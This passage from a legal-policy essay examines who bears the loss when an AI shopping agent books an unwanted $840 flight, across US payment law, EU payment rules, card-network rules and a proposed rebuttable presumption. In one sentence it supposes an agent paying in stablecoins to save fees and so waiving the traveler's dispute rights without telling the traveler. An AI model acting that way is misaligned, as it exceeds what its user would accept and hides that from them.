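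Lande also points out that consumers must have received no benefit from the transfer. That requirement is hard to meet for a traveler who holds a valid ticket, and harder for one who flew to Newark on it. Lande's own example is an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. He asks whether the platform fraudulently induced the consumer to hand over a card by suggesting that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. The official interpretation protects consumers whose access device someone obtained through fraud. But an honest mistake isn't fraud, so the consumer would need evidence that the platform had lied about its agent.

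Others are less confident than Goodwin that the law is settled. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments* lists the federal authorization framework among the unsettled questions. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would gain from Goodwin's reading, says only that consumers "may be liable". Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, says in Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet" on who must put things right when an agent buys something the user didn't request.

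The bank would probably win the Newark case, because the law favors it whether the court treats the platform as a person or the agent as a tool, and because the traveler received a usable ticket. Still, no court or regulator appears to have answered the question, so calling it "largely settled" is too strong, especially where the agent held only a single-use token.

Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that, from November 24, it may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Given Benton's point about contracts, the bank can't use this wording to make a consumer pay for a transfer that Regulation E treats as unauthorized. If Goodwin is right, the bank hardly needs this wording. In December, PYMNTS reported in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) that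 the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z also limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and the card issuer must prove that the use was authorized. But according to the Consumer Bankers Association, the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". This test is broader than Regulation E's because apparent authority depends on what a third party could reasonably believe.

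Here the check at execution affects the outcome. A $950 order would have failed the check, and the booking site could hardly have claimed to believe that the traveler wanted it. Passing the check against a mandate the traveler signed doesn't automatically create apparent authority, but it comes close to doing so.

Some orders should still make a seller suspicious. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent buying 500 apples instead of five. If the customer had set no limit on quantity, the order would pass the check, but a grocer who delivers to a two-person household every week might have reason to question it. The Newark ticket is less suspicious. The site knew that the passenger had a bag to recheck, so the traveler has some argument that it should have questioned the purchase, but booking sites sell tight connections every day and can't tell which buyers would object.

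A benefit to the cardholder can also defeat a claim of unauthorized use. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court held that he could not make the claim because he had benefited from the arrangement.

Credit card users have another route that doesn't depend on authority. They can dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin explains that the issuer must investigate the dispute and, if it is valid, credit the consumer's account, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss.

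The booking site delivered the ticket described in the signed order, so "not delivered as agreed" is a weak ground. "Not accepted" might work for a traveler who rejects the ticket as soon as the message arrives, but it is much weaker for someone who boarded the first flight. A bank employee has to fit the complaint into one of the categories, and FBT Gibbons expects many early disputes to depend on which category is closest. The site could therefore lose $840 after doing everything AP2 required. Goodwin adds that large merchants can shift the risk to the platform by contract, while smaller ones usually lack the bargaining power.

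### Business payments under Article 4A

Suppose the traveler is on a business trip, and the employer's agent wires payment to a travel agency from the company's account. Section 4A-202 (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025) treats a payment order as authorized if the customer authorized it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency", so apparent authority can be enough.

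An order can bind the company even without authority of any kind. Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* makes the order effective "whether or not authorized" if several conditions hold:

- The bank and the customer agreed to verify the authenticity of orders through a security procedure.
- The procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders.
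- The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions from the customer.

A procedure can be reasonable without being the best available. The Arizona Banker (2014) describes a suit by a customer called Choice against its bank over a fraudulent payment order. The bank had offered passwords, daily transfer limits, software that recognized the customer's computer, and dual control, under which a second employee approves each order. The court held that these were commercially reasonable for this customer and this bank, and rejected Choice's argument that a person at the bank had to review every order.

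Under Article 4A, the bank's security procedure only has to establish that the order came from the company. The bank doesn't have to consider whether a one-hour connection makes sense. Article 4A's closest equivalent to a mandate's constraints is a written restriction, such as a company's instruction to its bank to refuse transfers above $5,000. With that restriction in place, the company doesn't have to rely on its agent to respect the limit.

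Under an exception in Arizona Legislature's *47-4A203. Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, the bank can't keep the money if the customer proves that certain people did not cause the order, even indirectly. These people include anyone the customer ever entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* lists the others: anyone who got into the customer's transmitting facilities, or who obtained, from a source the customer controlled, information that helped breach the procedure. It doesn't matter whether the customer was at fault, and "information" includes software and access devices.

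The exception helps a company when a thief gained access through the bank, but not when the company's own AI agent placed the order, because the company entrusted an employee or a platform with setting up that agent. Even if software isn't a "person", the employee or the platform still caused the order indirectly. The statute also lets a bank give up some of its protection by written agreement, which a large customer might be able to negotiate.

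### Where the $840 ends up

The table assumes that the agent acted through a genuine account and that the complaint came after the payment.

| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the loss at first | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card | Traveler | A court finds that the traveler furnished no access device, gave no actual authority and received no benefit |
| Credit card, disputed as unauthorized | Traveler | The booking site had reason to doubt the order |
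| Credit card, disputed as not accepted | Booking site, if the issuer agrees | The traveler used the ticket |
| Wire from the employer's account | Employer | The bank skipped part of the procedure or ignored a written restriction |
| Stablecoin | Traveler | The seller refunds the money voluntarily |

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins. The payment settles at once, and neither the consumer nor the bank has a right to reverse it. An agent looking for the lowest fee could therefore pay this way and give up the traveler's dispute rights without telling the traveler.

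The platform chose the ticket, but it doesn't bear the loss at first in any row. To shift the loss to the platform, the traveler, the employer or the booking site has to bring a separate claim, usually under a contract.

### Card-network rules

Visa and Mastercard set rules that apply in addition to the statutes. FBT Gibbons reports that by April 2026 Visa's public rules required identity verification and a token issued for the purpose for agents' purchases. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, which the company handled through separate programs such as Agent Pay.

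According to Goodwin, Visa also requires platforms to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect what the user delegated, and keep records. A platform that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it.

These rules mainly determine who may pay and how. They also fit the Newark ticket poorly. Card networks sort payments into those the cardholder initiates and those a merchant initiates under an earlier approval. The ticket fits neither category, because the traveler wasn't present when the agent paid and may never have dealt with the booking site before.

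The networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions, which is more generous than the $50 and $500 limits. Benton notes that a bank must honor the promise if its account agreement incorporates it. But the promise doesn't help the cardholder if the bank classifies the purchase as authorized. FBT Gibbons calls purchases like the Newark ticket "misauthorized" because the agent followed its configured rules but went outside what the principal actually expected.

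In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Evidently a card company can cover such losses if it thinks the extra business is worth the cost.

### The case for finality

A bank cannot easily judge what a traveler wanted. It sees the amount and the payee, but under AP2 it does not see the conversation or the itinerary. If it saw both, the traveler would lose some privacy and the bank's payments staff would have to judge travel plans. FBT Gibbons expects payment companies to resist turning every dispute into an inquiry into what a person intended.

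The invented figures used earlier show how expensive such inquiries could be. Of 10,000 acts by agents, 90 led to complaints, and 30 of those complaints were justified. If every act was an $840 purchase, a tribunal that never made a mistake would return 30 × $840 = $25,200. At $280 per complaint, deciding all 90 would cost the same amount:

90 × $280 = $25,200.

A lawyer could charge $280 for less than an hour of work. Returning the money moves the loss from one party to another, so society gains only if the prospect of paying leads someone to prevent the next mistake.

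Sellers also need certainty. A hotel that receives a valid order for 40 rooms turns other guests away, and it can't sensibly do that if the buyer might cancel months later by producing an old conversation with an AI agent.

Defenders of finality can also point out that the principal chose the agent. The traveler could have picked another platform, set a lower limit or stayed to approve the order, while the bank and the booking site had no say in those choices. This argument is convincing when someone lends a card to a relative, because the lender has usually known that person's judgment for years and can ask them directly for the money back.

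It is much weaker for an AI agent. The traveler can't inspect the model, test it on a thousand trips or see whether the platform earns a commission from the booking site. The bank can't do these things either, so the traveler's inability to inspect the agent is a reason to make the platform pay but does little to justify making the bank pay.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, proposes allocating responsibility in advance, for example to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

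The platform can clearly prevent the harm from one-hour connections at the lowest cost. Suppose one booking in 1,000 strands a traveler at a cost of $400, an average of 40 cents per booking. Studying the itinerary takes $2 worth of the traveler's time, so few travelers should bother. For a large platform, the $40 constraint on connection times discussed earlier costs almost nothing per booking.

But the platform saves nothing by preventing losses that its customers bear. For a $40 rule, fear of angry customers is probably enough incentive. Liability matters more for expensive precautions, such as running a second model on every order, or for turning down a commission from a site that sells bad connections.

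State officials seem receptive to this reasoning. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported in November that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one official's nonbinding opinion, given at a banking conference. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

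The attorney's proposal would work well for the user who told an agent not to buy a shirt. It is harder to apply to the Newark ticket, because the agent didn't violate any instruction the traveler actually gave. Someone would have to decide whether the request implied a reasonable connection, an expensive inquiry that conclusive rules avoid.

A rule can be mechanical and still put the loss on the party best able to prevent it. Wagman cites the precedent of the card industry's move to chips, which made the party that hadn't adopted the new technology liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, without anyone having to investigate the cardholder's intentions. A similar rule for travel could make the platform pay whenever its agent books a connection shorter than a published minimum without first showing it to the user.

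Refunding every disputed purchase would be even simpler, but with the same invented figures, the platform would pay 90 × $840 = $75,600, including $50,400 to people whose agents had acted as authorized. FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may choose to cover their agents' errors up to a cap to win customers' trust. At the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, some participants doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability.

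For now the traveler has to sue or arbitrate, but participants in the same symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against platforms. Most online services require arbitration and rule out class actions. If the traveler gives up, the bank's answer becomes final, even though no tribunal has considered whether the agent did what the traveler wanted.

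## Presumptions that evidence of purpose can rebut

The law could also treat a passed check as creating a rebuttable presumption. A tribunal would assume that the traveler authorized the Newark ticket, but the traveler could produce evidence against that assumption.

### How a presumption works

The classic example is a mailed letter. A sender usually can't prove that a letter arrived, but can prove that they addressed it correctly, stamped it and mailed it. Once the sender proves this, courts presume that the letter arrived. The mailing is the basic fact and the arrival is the presumed fact. The addressee can dispute either fact by showing that the address was wrong or that nothing came.

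How hard this is depends on which burdens the addressee carries. A party with the burden of producing evidence loses unless they offer enough for a reasonable tribunal to find in their favor. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the tribunal still can't decide after hearing all the evidence. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal has to be. In most American civil cases, a fact only has to be more likely than not. For some claims, such as fraud, many courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which has no official percentage but means well above 50%.

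Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of producing evidence. If the addressee of a mailed letter testifies that it never came, most courts drop the presumption that it arrived and weigh the evidence as usual. A stronger kind of presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the addressee has to convince the court that the letter never arrived. California's Evidence Code has both kinds and treats the presumption about letters as the weaker kind.

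A presumption in the platform's favor helps only if the platform would otherwise have something to prove. A traveler who sues for breach of contract normally carries both burdens, so the weaker kind of presumption would not help the platform. That presumption matters much more where the law makes the defendant prove authorization, as European payment law does.

### The European rule on payment records

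If the Lisbon traveler paid from a Portuguese account, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) would apply. Under Article 72, when a customer denies authorizing a payment, the payment company must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, its record of the payment instrument's use is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment.

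Article 72 therefore stops a bank from treating its own log as conclusive, but the word "necessarily" still allows a court to find the log sufficient in a particular case.

The planned successor is Article 55 of the Payment Services Regulation. The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the company to prove that the customer authorized the payment, whereas PSD2 requires it to prove only that it authenticated the payment. The text also expressly applies the "not necessarily" rule to strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

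Before deciding that the customer authorized the payment, the company must invite them to describe the events leading up to it and consider their answer. It can't treat silence alone as an admission, or expect information that the customer couldn't reasonably have. A service that initiates payments from an account at another company has to prove authorization "within its sphere of competence". Dividing the burden of proof this way would be sensible under AP2, where each party sees only part of the transaction.

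This helps the traveler less than it might seem, because authorization under Article 49 means consent to the payment, in the form the customer and the company agreed on. A signed mandate to spend up to $900 at either of two sites is strong evidence of consent to pay one of them $840, even if the connection is short. Article 49 also treats a payment as unauthorized if a third party initiated it without the customer's consent. The user who told an agent not to buy a shirt could rely on that provision.

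Article 51 of the same regulation lets customers set spending limits, which work as a mechanical check because the company must refuse an order that exceeds them. Staying within the limit doesn't prove that the customer authorized the payment.

Authentication could matter more to the traveler than the rule on evidence. If the company fails to require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request can't avoid this requirement by being treated as a payment the merchant initiated. PSD2 also requires authentication of online payments to be tied to a specific amount and payee. The traveler used a fingerprint to approve a maximum amount and a choice of two sellers, and it is doubtful that this would meet the requirement.

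The new regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. A few days later, Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, explained that the European Parliament still had to vote, with signature and publication to follow. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the rules will start to apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, so PSD2 will govern such disputes until at least mid-2028.

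### Qualified seals

By contrast, the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 creates presumptions from technical facts. An electronic seal is an organization's counterpart to a personal signature. A "qualified" seal requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a certified device. Under Article 35, courts presume that data under such a seal is intact and comes from the organization the seal identifies. Under Article 41, they also presume that a qualified time stamp shows the correct date and time.

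If the platform had sealed and time-stamped the traveler's mandate on Monday, a European court would presume that it came from the platform, existed on Monday and hadn't changed since. These inferences are safe because a forger would have to defeat the cryptography or the certified device. But the seal would be just as valid if the mandate omitted half of what the traveler wanted.

The 2024 revision of eIDAS lets people carry verifiable statements about themselves in a digital wallet. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, gives the example "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a seller could check online. Rida explains that national civil law still determines how far the authority extends. An act beyond that authority generally doesn't bind the principal, except in cases of apparent authority.

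Under Article 13 of eIDAS, if a qualified trust service provider breaches its obligations and someone suffers a loss, the court presumes that the provider acted intentionally or negligently unless the provider proves otherwise. It makes sense for the provider to explain the failure, because the customer can't see how it happened. Someone suing a non-qualified provider has to prove intent or negligence.

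### Delaware's business judgment rule

Company directors have far more discretion than a travel agent, and Delaware's courts protect it through the business judgment rule. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder can rebut it by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The directors then normally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair. Unless the presumption is rebutted, the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose, however badly it turned out.

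In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at $55 a share, well above the market price. They decided in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement or seeing a valuation study. The court held that they had been grossly negligent, so the presumption didn't protect them.

Under the rule, the court avoids hindsight by examining the directors' loyalty and preparation. This approach would suit disputes over AI agents, because a log can show what information the agent had and contracts can show whether the platform earned a commission.

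The reasons for being so lenient with directors apply less well to an AI agent acting for a traveler. Courts don't want to discourage directors from taking on risky projects, and shareholders can spread their risk by investing in many companies. The traveler has only one trip to Denver, so can't spread the risk, and gains nothing if the agent takes chances with customs.

Delaware also varies the strength of its presumptions. Since 2025, if the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, a court generally presumes that the director has no personal interest in a transaction they aren't a party to. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut that presumption.

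### Why a reliable check may prove little

A platform defending the Newark ticket would probably begin with its success rate. In the invented figures used earlier, 9,603 of the 9,700 acts that passed the check, or 99%, were authorized. That overall rate isn't necessarily the probability that the Newark ticket was authorized.

But people are more likely to complain about unauthorized acts than authorized ones. Suppose complaining is easier than in the earlier example, perhaps because the platform has added a dispute button, and principals now contest 80 of the 97 unauthorized acts and 120 of the 9,603 authorized ones.

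| Acts that passed the check | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 80 | 17 | 97 |
| Authorized | 120 | 9,483 | 9,603 |
| Total | 200 | 9,500 | 9,700 |

Of the 200 contested acts, 80 (40%) were unauthorized. This share is higher than among all acts because principals contest 82% of unauthorized acts but only 1.2% of authorized ones, so an unauthorized act is about 66 times as likely to lead to a complaint.

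A tribunal can't use the passed check to sort these 200 cases, because all of them passed. The check was useful before the purchase, since it let through 98% of the acts that principals wanted but only 45% of those they didn't. The acts it stopped never became purchases, so they aren't among these cases.

A tribunal with no other evidence would still find for the platform under the ordinary standard, because 60% of the contested acts were authorized. It would be wrong in 80 cases. The majority also depends on how many principals with authorized purchases complain. If only 79 of those 9,603 principals had complained instead of 120, a rate of 0.8% rather than 1.2%, most of the contested acts would have been unauthorized. Platforms are unlikely to know the rate that precisely. It seems better to assign the burden according to who can produce and preserve the evidence.

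### A presumption for AI agents

The rule proposed here combines parts of the European and Delaware models and is not existing law. It would apply only between the principal and the platform, so banks and sellers could still rely on payment law.

The platform starts with the burden of proving that its agent had authority. It can earn a presumption by proving four basic facts:

- The principal approved the mandate on a screen that no language model controlled, and the signature is valid.
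- The act met every constraint in the mandate when the verifier checked it.
- The platform kept the request, everything the agent received before acting and any question it asked the principal, and has given the principal a copy.
- The platform's records show no sign that an outsider had taken control of the agent.

The presumed fact is that a reasonable agent with the same information would have believed the principal wanted the act. This is the objective half of the test for actual authority.

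The principal rebuts the presumption with evidence of purpose that was available to the agent before the act. This would include an instruction, such as "do not buy it", that never became a constraint, an email canceling the sales meeting, or a much better option in the search results. A wish that the principal never conveyed wouldn't count, nor would a bad outcome.

A commission that could have influenced the agent's choice should end the presumption automatically. As in Delaware, the platform would then have to prove that the choice was fair to the principal.

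The presumption's strength would depend on the stakes, how much the agent had to decide, and whether the principal knowingly confirmed the act.

| Situation | Effect of a passed check | What the principal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Very costly or irreversible act, wide discretion, no confirmation | No presumption | Only a denial; the platform has to prove authority |
| Ordinary purchase, some discretion, no confirmation | Shifts the burden of producing evidence | Enough evidence for a reasonable tribunal to find no authority |
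| Small purchase or narrow mandate | Also shifts the burden of persuasion | Evidence that makes lack of authority more likely than not |
| Principal confirmed after seeing the disputed feature | Shifts the burden of persuasion and raises the standard | Clear and convincing evidence, such as proof that the prompt was misleading |

The less discretion a constraint leaves the agent, the better it shows what the principal wanted. An office that supplies a part number has practically chosen the toner itself, whereas the traveler described a whole class of tickets. The principal's confirmation counts only if the confirmation prompt showed the feature in dispute.

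Small purchases get a stronger presumption because a $280 review of a $4 purchase makes no sense. A platform could then make the same bad $4 purchase a million times. A regulator could sample the records and withdraw the presumption for any kind of purchase that often goes wrong.

People would also argue about which of the four levels applies. Fixed dollar amounts would settle most of those arguments but produce some odd results near the boundaries.

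### The presumption applied to the Newark ticket

The $840 ticket belongs in the second row because the agent chose the itinerary and nobody asked the traveler about the connection. The platform proves the basic facts and hands over its log. In the log the traveler finds the three-hour connection for $870, and that evidence is enough to end the presumption. The platform then has to persuade the tribunal that a reasonable agent would have taken the cheaper ticket anyway. It might succeed if the traveler had asked for the lowest possible fare or had often booked tight connections, but otherwise the traveler should win.

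Some more invented numbers show how much the log can add. Suppose that a clearly better option at a slightly higher price appears in the logs of 60% of contested acts that were unauthorized and 10% of those that were authorized. Before anyone opens the log, the odds that the Newark ticket was unauthorized are 80 to 120, or 2 to 3. Finding the $870 ticket multiplies them by six:

2/3 × 60%/10% = 4, or an 80% chance that the ticket was unauthorized.

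If the log shows no such option, the chance falls from 40% to about 23%. Good records therefore help an honest platform as well as its customers.

If Newark was the only ticket under $900 that arrived by Friday, the case is closer, as it would be without a presumption. The one-hour connection might still end the presumption, but the platform would then have a good answer.

If the platform had deleted the search results, it would get no presumption. It would have to prove authority from the request and the mandate alone, neither of which mentions a one-hour connection.

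### Could the presumption harden into a final answer?

Delaware's history gives some reason to worry that a presumption people can rebut in theory may be almost impossible to rebut in practice. In 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, its legislature allowed companies to adopt charter clauses freeing directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such clauses became very common, so a shareholder who proves that careless directors caused a loss often can't recover any money from them.

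A platform could try something similar by stating in its terms that the customer accepts any act within the mandate, so the presumption would have to be one that consumers can't waive.

Britain's Post Office scandal is a more serious warning. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The people who ran local post offices could in principle have rebutted that presumption when the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. But the records of Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, and the Post Office didn't disclose what it knew. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's data.

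Those were criminal trials, with consequences far worse than a lost fare, but they show why disclosure has to come before the presumption. If travelers had to rebut the presumption before requesting the log, many would lose without ever learning about the $870 ticket.

The European duty to invite an explanation would also help, because it stops a clerk from closing the case as soon as the check passes again. Platforms could publish how often customers rebut the presumption. A rate close to zero over thousands of disputes would suggest that the presumption had become conclusive in practice.

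### Would customers abuse it?

Some buyers who have merely changed their minds will try to use any rule that lets them reopen a purchase. If the fare to Denver drops to $600 the day after the purchase, the traveler has a reason to search the log for a pretext to reopen it.

Requiring evidence from before the purchase should filter out many of these complaints. Suppose 70 of the 80 people with justified complaints can point to such evidence in the records, but only 20 of the other 120 can. The table compares the results if every contested act was an $840 purchase and a full review costs $280 and is always right. It excludes the cost of a first look at the log.

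| Rule | Full reviews | Cost of reviews | Unauthorized purchases not refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed check is final | 0 | $0 | 80, worth $67,200 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 90 | $25,200 | 10, worth $8,400 |
| Full review of every complaint | 200 | $56,000 | None |

With these figures, reviewing every complaint would cost $30,800 more than applying the presumption and return only $8,400 more to customers. The result depends on how well the records separate justified complaints from unjustified ones. If 100 of the 120 people with unjustified complaints could also find something plausible, the presumption would save hardly anything.

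Some customers might add "make sure it's comfortable" to every request so they can cite it later. That shouldn't help them much, because the test is what a reasonable agent would have understood. Such an agent might take "comfortable" to rule out a night on an airport bench, but hardly a middle seat in economy.

A short deadline would also limit speculation. The Council of the European Union's text requires customers to notify the company without undue delay after they learn of a disputed payment, and no later than 18 months after the debit. For a plane ticket, a deadline of a few days after the confirmation arrives would be more suitable. The period would have to start later if the confirmation didn't show the connection.

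### The platform holds the evidence

The presumption's reliability depends on the records behind it, and the customer has few of them. American courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence, but the main federal rule, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is fairly weak. It lets a court tell a jury to assume that the lost information was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A platform that routinely deletes search results after 30 days, with no dispute in sight, would probably not be penalized. If preservation is a basic fact, a platform without the records doesn't get the presumption, whatever its intent.

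Luitel proposes connecting different companies' records by giving each task a random reference number. The number would be included in every request and recorded by the platform, the retailer and the payment service. The platform would also keep the original request with the constraints it derived from that request, so investigators could compare the two. The reference number should be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, because even a random number can reveal a person's activity across several services.

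On July 21, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require some of these records, S. 5051, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026, or AI AGENT Act. It covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. These agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit.

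Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, from the user's request to the outcome. A record of actions might also give the traveler too little detail, since it could show which offer the agent bought without showing which others it had received.

DWT (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the bill would also impose duties that users can't waive, including a duty to follow their "instructions and expectations". The word "expectations" could cover a sensible connection. But the bill doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. In one of DWT's examples, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", and the agent makes a far more expensive booking than the user expected.

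The bill would create a rebuttable presumption that a company certified by a recognized body complies with its duties under the act. For the Newark ticket, this presumption has the same weakness as the 99% figure. A certificate may be good evidence that a platform's agents usually follow their users' expectations, but the tribunal has to judge a purchase that somebody has already picked out as an exception.

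When DWT wrote, the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

NIST has started on the technical side, though only with questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a form that nobody can secretly alter, and how to tie an agent's acts to a human's authorization so that nobody can plausibly deny the connection. One possible area of work is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would help a tribunal establish what the agent had notice of.

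A complete record of what the agent received would be more useful in applying the presumption than a log of its stated intent, because a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and its comment period closed on April 2, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, was due to discuss the next steps at a conference on November 10. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide for companies, with worked examples.

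Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside organizations, where the organization can monitor both the agent and the systems it uses. This would cover an employer whose agent books business trips. Consumer agents that deal with outside sellers might come in a later phase, so for now the Lisbon traveler depends on whatever records the platform chooses to keep.
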